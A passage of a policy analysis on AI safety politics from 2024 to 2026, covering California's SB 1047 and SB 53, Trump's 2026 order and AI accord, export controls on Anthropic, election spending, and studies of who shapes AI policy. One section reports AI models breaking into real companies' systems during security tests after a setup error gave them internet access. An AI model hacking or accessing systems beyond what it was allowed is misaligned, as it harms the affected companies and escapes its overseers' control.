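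Three weeks later the summit series that had begun at Bletchley continued in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests several causes for the shift, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense that countries were racing one another. The French organisers had changed the summit's name well before Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have caused that change.

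Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new names dropped the parts of "safety" that Cruz had attacked, but both bodies kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, the work that people worried about extreme risks had wanted most.

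CAISI's supporters also defended it on grounds that its critics found hard to reject. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Sen. Budd's office, they praised it for comparing Chinese models with American ones and exposing security flaws.

### Why Britain's institute kept its friends

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) lists Britain as the exception in a bad year for AI safety policy. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 mostly kept the AI commitments Rishi Sunak's Conservatives had made.

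A Conservative prime minister had founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, so his party could hardly attack it as a Labour project. Labour had no reason to close it either, since its manifesto promised to go further by imposing binding rules on the companies building the most powerful models, though it had not introduced them by the end of 2025. The institute had no power over any company, so no company needed to lobby against it, and the AI companies had something to gain from its expertise. It also started with its own budget of £100 million, whereas the American institute was tied to an executive order that contained dozens of contested instructions on other subjects.

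The British institute therefore had support from the next government and imposed no duties on industry, two of the conditions that seemed to protect a policy. Because Britain hasn't tried binding rules, its experience doesn't show which condition mattered more. Labour's delay in writing such rules suggests that it, too, expected them to meet more opposition.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. Cruz championed it in the Senate, where he tied it to federal money for broadband. The ban would have stopped states from regulating advanced models and from protecting children or musicians from AI fakes, and it annoyed Republican governors who wanted to pass their own laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where the music industry had won a law against imitated voices,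 abandoned a compromise with Cruz and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it had clearly lost. Safety groups had lobbied against the ban, but so had child protection groups, state attorneys general and musicians, who were defending laws against harms that had already happened. The two sides of the "distraction" argument were allies here, and the groups concerned with present harms won most of the votes.

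Despite the vote, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress by August to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or a judge could cancel those laws.

### A smaller bill

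After the veto Newsom had asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on advanced AI. In June 2025 they recommended making companies publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he had vetoed the first one. (One of the three advisers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.)

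| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million annual revenue for the main duties |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
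| Serious incidents | Report to attorney general | Report to state emergency office |

Amodei is nearly right to say the law applies only to the very largest companies, but smaller developers that pass the computing threshold must also report incidents and publish some information about new models.

The smaller bill, rather than changed politics, is the obvious explanation for why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed, since Wiener, the governor and the party in power were the same in both years. Wiener had removed the provisions that companies had fought hardest. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Most leading developers were already publishing safety plans, so the law mainly required them to continue and to be truthful about it.

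Politics had also changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance. A year later, Trump had revoked Biden's order and the Senate had refused to stop states from acting, so leaving the matter to Washington meant doing nothing about it. Newsom had also become one of the president's most prominent opponents. These changes probably explain why he wanted a law, but they don't easily explain why he accepted one with no audits and no ban on dangerous releases. There is also little sign that he would have signed SB 1047 in 2025. I think he signed the new bill mainly because it was narrower.

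### Was the window too small?

In December 2024, after the veto and the presidential election, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the AI policy think tank KIRA, argued that advocates had attempted more than the policy window opened by ChatGPT allowed. In his view, they asked for rules on systems that did not yet exist, so companies saw the costs at once while the public saw no benefit, and they gained partisan allies and organised opponents. Leicht thought they should have used the window to build and protect expert bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, and waited to seek binding rules until the danger was easier to see.

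Much of his account has held up. The institutes outlived the order, and Britain's, which was the least politically controversial, did best. His account also fits Lowi's expectation that a campaign meets serious resistance when it asks government to impose obligations on businesses.

Leicht was less successful on two other points. He expected the coalition against SB 1047 to be more effective the next time, but Wiener got SB 53 passed within ten months of the article. The failed bill may have helped, because Newsom's veto message committed him to finding an alternative and led to the expert report behind SB 53. Leicht also warned that advocates had lost credibility by stressing AI's help with biological weapons before the evidence supported it. Their concern looked much less premature in May 2025, when Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that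 the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

His advice to wait depends on smaller accidents happening before a large one, as he acknowledged. Advocates who expected sudden improvements in AI had good reason to seek binding rules in 2023, even with poor odds. Their choice of policy instruments is harder to defend. Biden's order combined their most important measure with many unrelated ones in a form the next president could revoke, whereas SB 53 required much less but was a statute.

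## Washington's return to AI risk, 2026

The Trump administration began in 2025 by rejecting Biden's approach to AI safety. By December 2026 its officials were publishing the dates by which six technology companies had promised to hire outside safety auditors. Most of the change happened between May and December 2026.

### The order Trump nearly signed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal testing institute, acted first. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let it examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so Trump's officials were extending a practice that Biden's officials had started.

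Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He also feared America would lose its technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that must approve drugs before they can be sold, but the May draft already ruled out any such approval (Tech Policy Press). The draft let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the maximum to 30 days.

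The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a process, voluntary for developers at every step, that begins with classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision while still building the model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and may help officials choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start fixing weaknesses early.

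Trump's order covers only hacking ability, unlike Biden's, and the White House insisted in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). Trump's test is better designed in one respect, because the NSA will measure the dangerous ability directly instead of using computing power as a stand-in.

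Much of the order resembles Clinton's 1998 directive. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearing house where companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws, again voluntarily. It also gives the NSA a say over commercial products, which Congress had tried to prevent in 1987. There was no comparable outcry this time, perhaps because the NSA's decision imposes no obligations.

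### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter to Anthropic that went much further than the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Late that Friday Anthropic turned both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

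Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that a particular product needs a licence without first publishing a rule. The department had restricted Nvidia the same way in 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown described the extension of export controls to AI models as unprecedented.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models. The two actions were legally compatible because the disclaimer applies only to the section of the order that creates the voluntary framework. It did not affect the Commerce Department's existing export powers.

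The government did not publish its letter, and Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It was not clear what Anthropic had changed or promised in return (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The models' capabilities may have frightened officials. Officials may also have been readier to act against Anthropic than against a friendlier company, because Sacks had been accusing it of fear-mongering since 2025. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations without the letter.

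The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant, because a company deciding whether to show its next model to officials now knew that officials could force a product off the market overnight. The framework remained confidential, and on 9 September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

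### An accord, a task force and a deadline

On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch at the White House and agreed to a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. They promised to work with independent auditors, to make their boards responsible for checking compliance, and to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

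Trump called the accord "morally binding", in effect conceding that no court can enforce it. Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which left room for both Sacks's and Amodei's views.

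Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The force is also meant to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

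The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due in February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Separate groups of experts had brought each of these concerns to Washington over the previous forty years, and one committee now had to report on all three.

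On 3 December officials met the six companies again and set the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

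| Date in 2026 | Step | What it requires of companies |
|---|---|---|
| May | Early testing by CAISI | Nothing beyond what they agreed to |
| 2 June | Executive order on new models | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |
| 12 June | Commerce letter to Anthropic | A licence for two models, until 30 June |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Audits and controls, unenforceable |
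| 4 October | Task force | Nothing so far |
| 3 December | Dates for the accord | Auditors hired by 31 December, unenforceable |

Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 and its compulsory audits, agreed to audits in 2026 on much easier terms. Each company will choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor, and nobody has said what happens if the auditor finds something wrong.

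### The four signs again

Trump's June order satisfies the first sign, a directive from the president. The second, an office with staff, is doubtful. The task force is made up mostly of senior officials with other jobs, and it was set up to write a report. CAISI does the testing, but it dates from 2023. The June order also told the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force programme, which by then had brought in ten people in total, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

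The order provides no new money. It directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for finding software flaws, and it applies "subject to the availability of appropriations".

There were also almost no binding duties. Federal agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own defences, as they had under Clinton's directive, while companies' participation was voluntary. The exception was the letter of 12 June, which imposed a stricter duty than anything in Biden's order, but only on one company and for less than three weeks.

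### Why officials changed course

The best-documented cause of the June order is the new models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the order deals with computer defence, and the NSA's tests will measure only hacking ability. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) also names the emergence of more capable models as the catalyst, and calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted such measures. Officials could test this danger themselves, as they never could with predictions about superintelligence. Responsibility for it also fell to agencies that had worried about hackers since the 1980s.

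By the time of the accord, AI models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September that its models had done so during security tests. Anthropic said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI reported similar incidents. Anthropic's disclosures came too late to explain the June order, but they clearly shaped the accord, in which the companies promised to prevent such break-ins. The December commitments repeat the promise in nearly the same words. In Birkland's terms, the break-ins were focusing events that revealed a potential for more harm than they caused, and the companies themselves made them public.

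Company chiefs pushed both for and against restraint. In September Amodei and his counterparts at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). The accord that followed within weeks did not slow development, and Trump used the occasion to support more data centres. Industry's influence is easier to see in May, when calls from technology leaders reportedly delayed an order that Trump then signed in a weaker form. That account rests on unnamed sources, but the cut from 90 days to 30 can be confirmed by comparing the two texts.

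Think tanks and earlier officials had already written down most of the ideas. Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked the Senate for independent assessors in 2023, the governments at Bletchley had discussed testing before release, and CAISI had been doing such testing for two years. This fits Cairney's advice to have the solution ready. But while there is a public record of RAND passing a draft to Biden's staff, there is none of a think tank doing so with Trump's. The signers of the September letter, at least, seem to have had no part in writing the framework, since they were asking to see it. Earlier advocates probably had the most influence through CAISI, which survived the change of president and could start testing in May without a new law.

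Public opinion favoured action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. Many communities were also fighting new data centres, which was awkward for Republicans facing elections on 3 November. A Reuters report carried by the Straits Times describes mounting pressure on the administration, but that is a reporter's judgement, and no official has said that the polls led to the accord. Still, the accord suited Trump, who needed to look responsive five weeks before an election without annoying companies whose executives were among his largest donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main political committee in 2025.

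The accord does not seem to have been purely for the election, though, since officials could have dropped it on 4 November but instead set its first deadlines a month later.

### From advising to campaigning

For a decade, people worried about AI risk had mostly funded experts. In 2026 they also funded election advertising, largely because opponents of AI regulation had started to. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Conway and Marc Andreessen had fought SB 1047.

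Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, the main group on the other side, to support candidates who favour safety rules. Carson had also helped start Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the September letter. Anthropic gave Public First's network $20 million in February 2026. Two newer groups joined during the campaign. Most of the figures below come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which draws on election filings and press reports up to mid-October.

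| Group | Aim | Sums known by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Discourage AI regulation | $28.4 million spent, more than $20 million left |
| Public First | Support AI safety rules | $20 million from Anthropic, $3 million of its latest spending to help Scott Wiener |
| Tomorrow Together | Support AI safety rules | $4 million in spending announced |
| Guardrails Alliance | Support AI safety rules | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |

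Leading the Future had spent or still held about $50 million, roughly half of what it advertised at its launch. Part of the gap is $25 million that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI staff protested, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin conclude that it now faces a safety coalition willing to outspend it. They are not neutral, since their newsletter helped provoke the staff protest. They were right about the trend, but the sums they list for the safety groups that October come to about $9 million, far below what Leading the Future had already spent.

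The group's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's law on advanced AI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the group may have helped replace one supporter of regulation with another. In the general election it put much of its money into races that were not close, including $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

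The Democratic wave in November makes the effect of this money very hard to isolate. If a safety group backed a Democrat who would have lost by one point in an ordinary year, a four-point national shift towards her party would have made her win by three without any help, and the group would still count her as a success. An industry group that backed her opponent would look ineffective for the same reason. Groups also choose their candidates, so one that prefers safe seats will have an excellent record even if its advertisements have no effect.

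Subtracting the national swing wouldn't solve the problem, because AI may have contributed to that swing. If anger about data centres moved voters against Republicans everywhere, the swing would include part of the issue's effect, even in districts with no AI-related spending.

Primaries are a somewhat fairer test because both candidates have the same party label. But Bores's defeat was a single race with many local causes, and nobody knows how he would have done without the $8.2 million. The money could also work without changing any votes, if it makes sitting legislators afraid to propose rules. Lasher's conversion is evidence against that, but it is also a single case.

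### Briefing members of Parliament

British law limits what parties and outside groups may spend on elections, and campaigners there have relied on persuasion. In September 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began asking members of both Houses of Parliament for meetings. Its staff explained the risk of extinction and then asked each politician to sign a public statement, which repeats the 2023 warning that reducing this risk should be a global priority.

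The first staffers and members who saw the draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but the group kept the word. By February 2026, by its own count, more than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum had signed, about 7 percent of the two Houses. One of its staff had by then given more than 140 briefings. Dividing signatures by briefings would not give a success rate, because some briefings went to the same people or to their assistants, and members who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who don't.

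ControlAI at first asked politicians only to recognize the danger, which carries little political risk. Once it had a group of supporters, it began arguing for the prohibition itself, and some members have since called for one in debates. The wider AI campaign had followed a similar sequence since 2015, but ControlAI went through it in about a year and a half and in one parliament.

The government has not adopted the prohibition, and Labour's promised rules for developers of the most powerful models are still not law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. His language is closer to ControlAI's than anything Sunak's government said in early 2023. But he spoke after a summer of disclosed break-ins by AI models, so the briefings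 may have prepared some of his audience without influencing him.

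## What studies show about who shapes AI policy

Most evidence about who influenced particular decisions on AI comes from documents, dates and participants' recollections. Since 2021, researchers have also looked for patterns across many cases by running experiments on legislators, counting tweets, comparing texts and interviewing insiders. The studies with the strongest causal claims measure very small outcomes, such as a click on a link, while studies of national policy can usually show only that two things are similar.

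### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on nearly every state legislator in the United States. With a think tank that they describe as leading and non-partisan but do not name, they emailed about 7,300 legislative offices about AI and invited them to a webinar that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email.

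Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each version also presented AI as an issue of either economic and international competition or ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match.

The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their paper on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, and in a later summary Schiff and Schiff add that this was true of both parties.

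The six versions were assigned at random, so legislators already interested in AI were spread evenly across them, and the differences must have come from the emails.

But the differences are in clicks and sign-ups. A click takes a second, and an assistant may have made it. The researchers did not measure whether any office later proposed a bill or voted differently. The percentages are also relative. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, a 34 percent rise would mean only 67 of every 1,000. Every office received an email from the same think tank, so the experiment compares ways of writing to legislators and can't show whether writing to them has any effect.

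The results give some support to the designers of Dark Winter, who believed that senior officials needed an experience more than another report. Stories held legislators' attention at least as well as facts, even on a technical subject. Offices responded most in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need the information most and are the hardest to reach.

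Adam Zelizer, another political scientist, measured an outcome closer to policy, whether a briefing changed a legislator's position on a bill. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest, in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four each, picked at random. He used the other 12 bills to estimate what each legislator would have done without a briefing. The Niskanen Center presents the result as an optimistic account in which lawmakers do respond to expertise.

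Zelizer's study was not about AI, and he briefed legislators on behalf of a group of their colleagues, so they might be less receptive to an outside think tank. His method of briefing legislators on some randomly chosen bills and not others also would not work on a presidential directive, because nobody could have randomly chosen which parts of Biden's 2023 AI order RAND could influence.

### Who pays attention first?

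Researchers who can't run an experiment can at least check who took up an issue first. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether Congress takes up AI before or after the public does. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He counted them by week and used keywords to identify those that discussed AI as innovation, as an ethical problem or as competition between countries.

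When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual week-to-week variation, congressional tweeting that week was 22 percent above its average. When Congress tweeted more, public tweeting rose by only 2.4 percent. A second model, which included the newspaper and tracked effects over later weeks, also suggested that the public led and Congress followed.

The effect amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. (Schiff gives Congress's average as 6.7 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets in three years works out at more than nine, which would reduce the 22 percent to about 16.)

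The pattern held for AI in general and for AI as innovation. For ethics and international competition, Schiff found no reliable link between the public's tweets and those of Congress. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, and competition from almost none to about a quarter, so something other than the public on Twitter must have been influencing members. Schiff suggests that members may listen only to experts on military and geopolitical questions, which fits the mandate Congress gave Schmidt's commission in 2018. But he did not measure what think tanks or officials were telling members, so his results are consistent with expert influence but do not show that it occurred.

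An outside event could have made the public and Congress tweet at the same time, and he warns against reading the results as simple cause and effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, since many of them probably work in technology or sell it. The data end three years before ChatGPT was released.

### How AI picked up party labels

In December 2021, the two researchers who ran the email experiment and a colleague followed it up with a survey of state legislators. They emailed 7,355 people, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of just under 2 percent. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines the survey with the histories of four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

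Sixty-five percent of the legislators surveyed wanted to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about what to do, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so one person's answer moves the Democratic figures by more than two points, and legislators who finish a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

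The four laws show how the agreement could break down or survive. In 2019 Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, Chaney and his allies argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept a rule opening it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

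In Illinois, a 2019 bill that required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, and a group of Republicans voted against it. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines. The next year, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it.

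Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI became partisan when legislators tied it to a subject on which the parties already disagreed, such as race or the size of government. Some advocates avoided this by presenting their bill as part of a less divisive subject, which the paper calls "subsystem shopping". The term is more exact than "framing" as Kingdon's followers use it. The tactic works partly because a new technology does not clearly belong to any one subject.

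The Idaho law is also the best-documented case of outside influence in any of these studies. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend the bill. Those companies lose business when software lets more defendants go home without bail. Clayton told the committee that transparency was the heart of the bill, whether or not anyone could solve the problem of bias, and the final law followed that view. The case is a reason to check who is behind calls for AI regulation, since some come from businesses that AI would replace.

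Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law, so they would have missed any that partisanship killed. None of the four laws dealt with extreme risks. The researchers surveyed legislators only once, before ChatGPT, so they could not measure whether their views changed. Their view that AI has become more partisan since then rests on later polls and events, including the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute.

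### Ten thousand comments

On 6 February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what to put in the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered while discarding Biden's AI policy. The office received 10,068 submissions and published them in April. The 28-page plan came out on 23 July, so researchers could compare what people had asked for with what the administration adopted.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the submissions. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93 percent came from individuals, and most of these were very short and hostile to AI. About 95 percent of the individuals' submissions concerned copyright. The other large group, 721 organisations, made 4,784 recommendations. Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls. The companies building the most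 advanced models wrote about infrastructure and deregulation and tended to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to assign each submission one or two of six general outlooks, and read 45 submissions closely. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and little regulation, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and voluntary standards. Anthropic was nearly alone among the companies in asking for mandatory tests, which it wanted for models that might threaten national security.

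Some of their choices affect the result. Two language models classified a submission's outlook the same way only about 85 percent of the time. The "civil society" category, which held 9,318 of the 9,583 submissions they kept, includes individuals, universities, every trade association and at least one company, PepsiCo. They discarded another 485 submissions as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam", though that seems to express a clear opinion about policy. They published in June, a month before the plan, so they can show what each group wanted but not which groups got what they wanted.

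Two later studies compare submissions with the plan itself. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software that groups words into topics, and concluded that the plan mainly reflects what the private sector wrote about security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about AI's effect on life, and the plan reflects their concerns less. *AI in every home*, by two staff members of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, compares the plan with about 755 submissions from organisations.

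| Subject | Who raised it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and energy | Companies and many other organisations | Promised faster permits and a better grid, going further than most had asked |
| AI education and retraining | Many organisations | Included it |
| "Woke AI" | A few organisations | Made it a top priority |
| Overriding state AI laws | Large technology companies and investors | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
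| Copyright | Nearly all the individuals and many organisations | Left it out |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Left it out |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Added nothing beyond technical work at NIST |

IAPP lists overriding state AI laws among the ideas that came from the administration, because the 755 organisations as a group had not stressed it. But Carvão and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investment firms had all asked Washington to do this. On this issue, the plan looks independent if each organisation counts equally, and responsive to industry if the largest companies count for more.

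### Why a match proves little

Even if the plan and the companies' submissions had agreed on everything, the companies might still have had no effect on the plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, the request for comments already stated the plan's purpose, which was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Because the administration had already included the industry's main wish in the request, a plan that followed the request would resemble the companies' submissions even if no official had read them.

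Companies also adjust what they write to suit the reader. A company that wants a permit for a power line will say the line helps the United States stay ahead of China, because it knows officials care about that. When a company's arguments resemble the government's priorities, the government may have influenced the company.

Topic analysis is also hard to interpret because two organisations can write about the same subject and want opposite things. Anthropic asked for stronger export controls on chips and some model weights, while Meta opposed controls on the weights of open models. Software that counts topics would label both positions "export controls", so a plan that covers the subject would seem to reflect both companies' views.

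Finally, a company with good access may get what it wants in a conversation with officials and file its comment afterwards for the record. The comment would then match the policy even though the company's influence came entirely from the conversation.

The plan's omissions are slightly better evidence of industry influence. More than 9,000 individuals sent submissions, nearly all of them worried about copyright, but the plan does not mention copyright. This doesn't show that companies kept it out. Trump said in his speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, and he may have believed this without industry persuading him.

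A better test is to compare a policy's draft with its final version, as one can with Trump's June 2026 order. Colombia's 2024 AI roadmap allows the same comparison. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) describes how the country's science ministry published a draft, took comments for just over a week, and released the final version six days later. Only 73 people responded. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had used the comments to refine its proposals, but they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

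They also examined consultations in Australia and the United States. A Commerce Department agency ran the American one in 2024, as part of a study that Biden's order required of AI models whose weights anyone can download. Aaronson (2025) had already criticised that consultation in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. The agency asked 52 questions and received 326 comments, mostly from people with a direct stake in the answer, but gave no details of the comments in its final report.

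Australia did more. It received 510 submissions, held meetings across two months, and published a response that linked requests for specialist oversight to a new temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which had set up something people had asked for. The US agency did not explain how it used the comments, so officials may have read every one carefully, but outsiders cannot tell.

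The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has suggested that organisations might have more influence than individuals, even when officials read everything, because agencies that write binding rules have to answer serious technical and legal objections. People who can write in those terms therefore decide what the agency spends its time on. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on American rules in general, fits her theory. In its sample, 63 percent of the concerns raised by industry were economic and 67 percent of those raised by law firms were legal, while individuals' concerns were spread over every subject. The theory applies less well to the Action Plan, which was not a rule, and officials had no duty to answer anyone.

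### Interviews, news stories and hearings

To study whether companies have captured AI policy, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing the policy agenda, 13 described ordinary advocacy, and 10 described influence through academic research.

The interviews with 17 experts are most useful for identifying methods of influence that don't appear in public records. They also separate two meanings of regulatory capture that are confused in the political argument. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, he meant that it wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Evidence for one kind of capture is not evidence for the other. The sample is also too small to show how common any method is,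 particularly if the researchers found the experts through the same professional circle.

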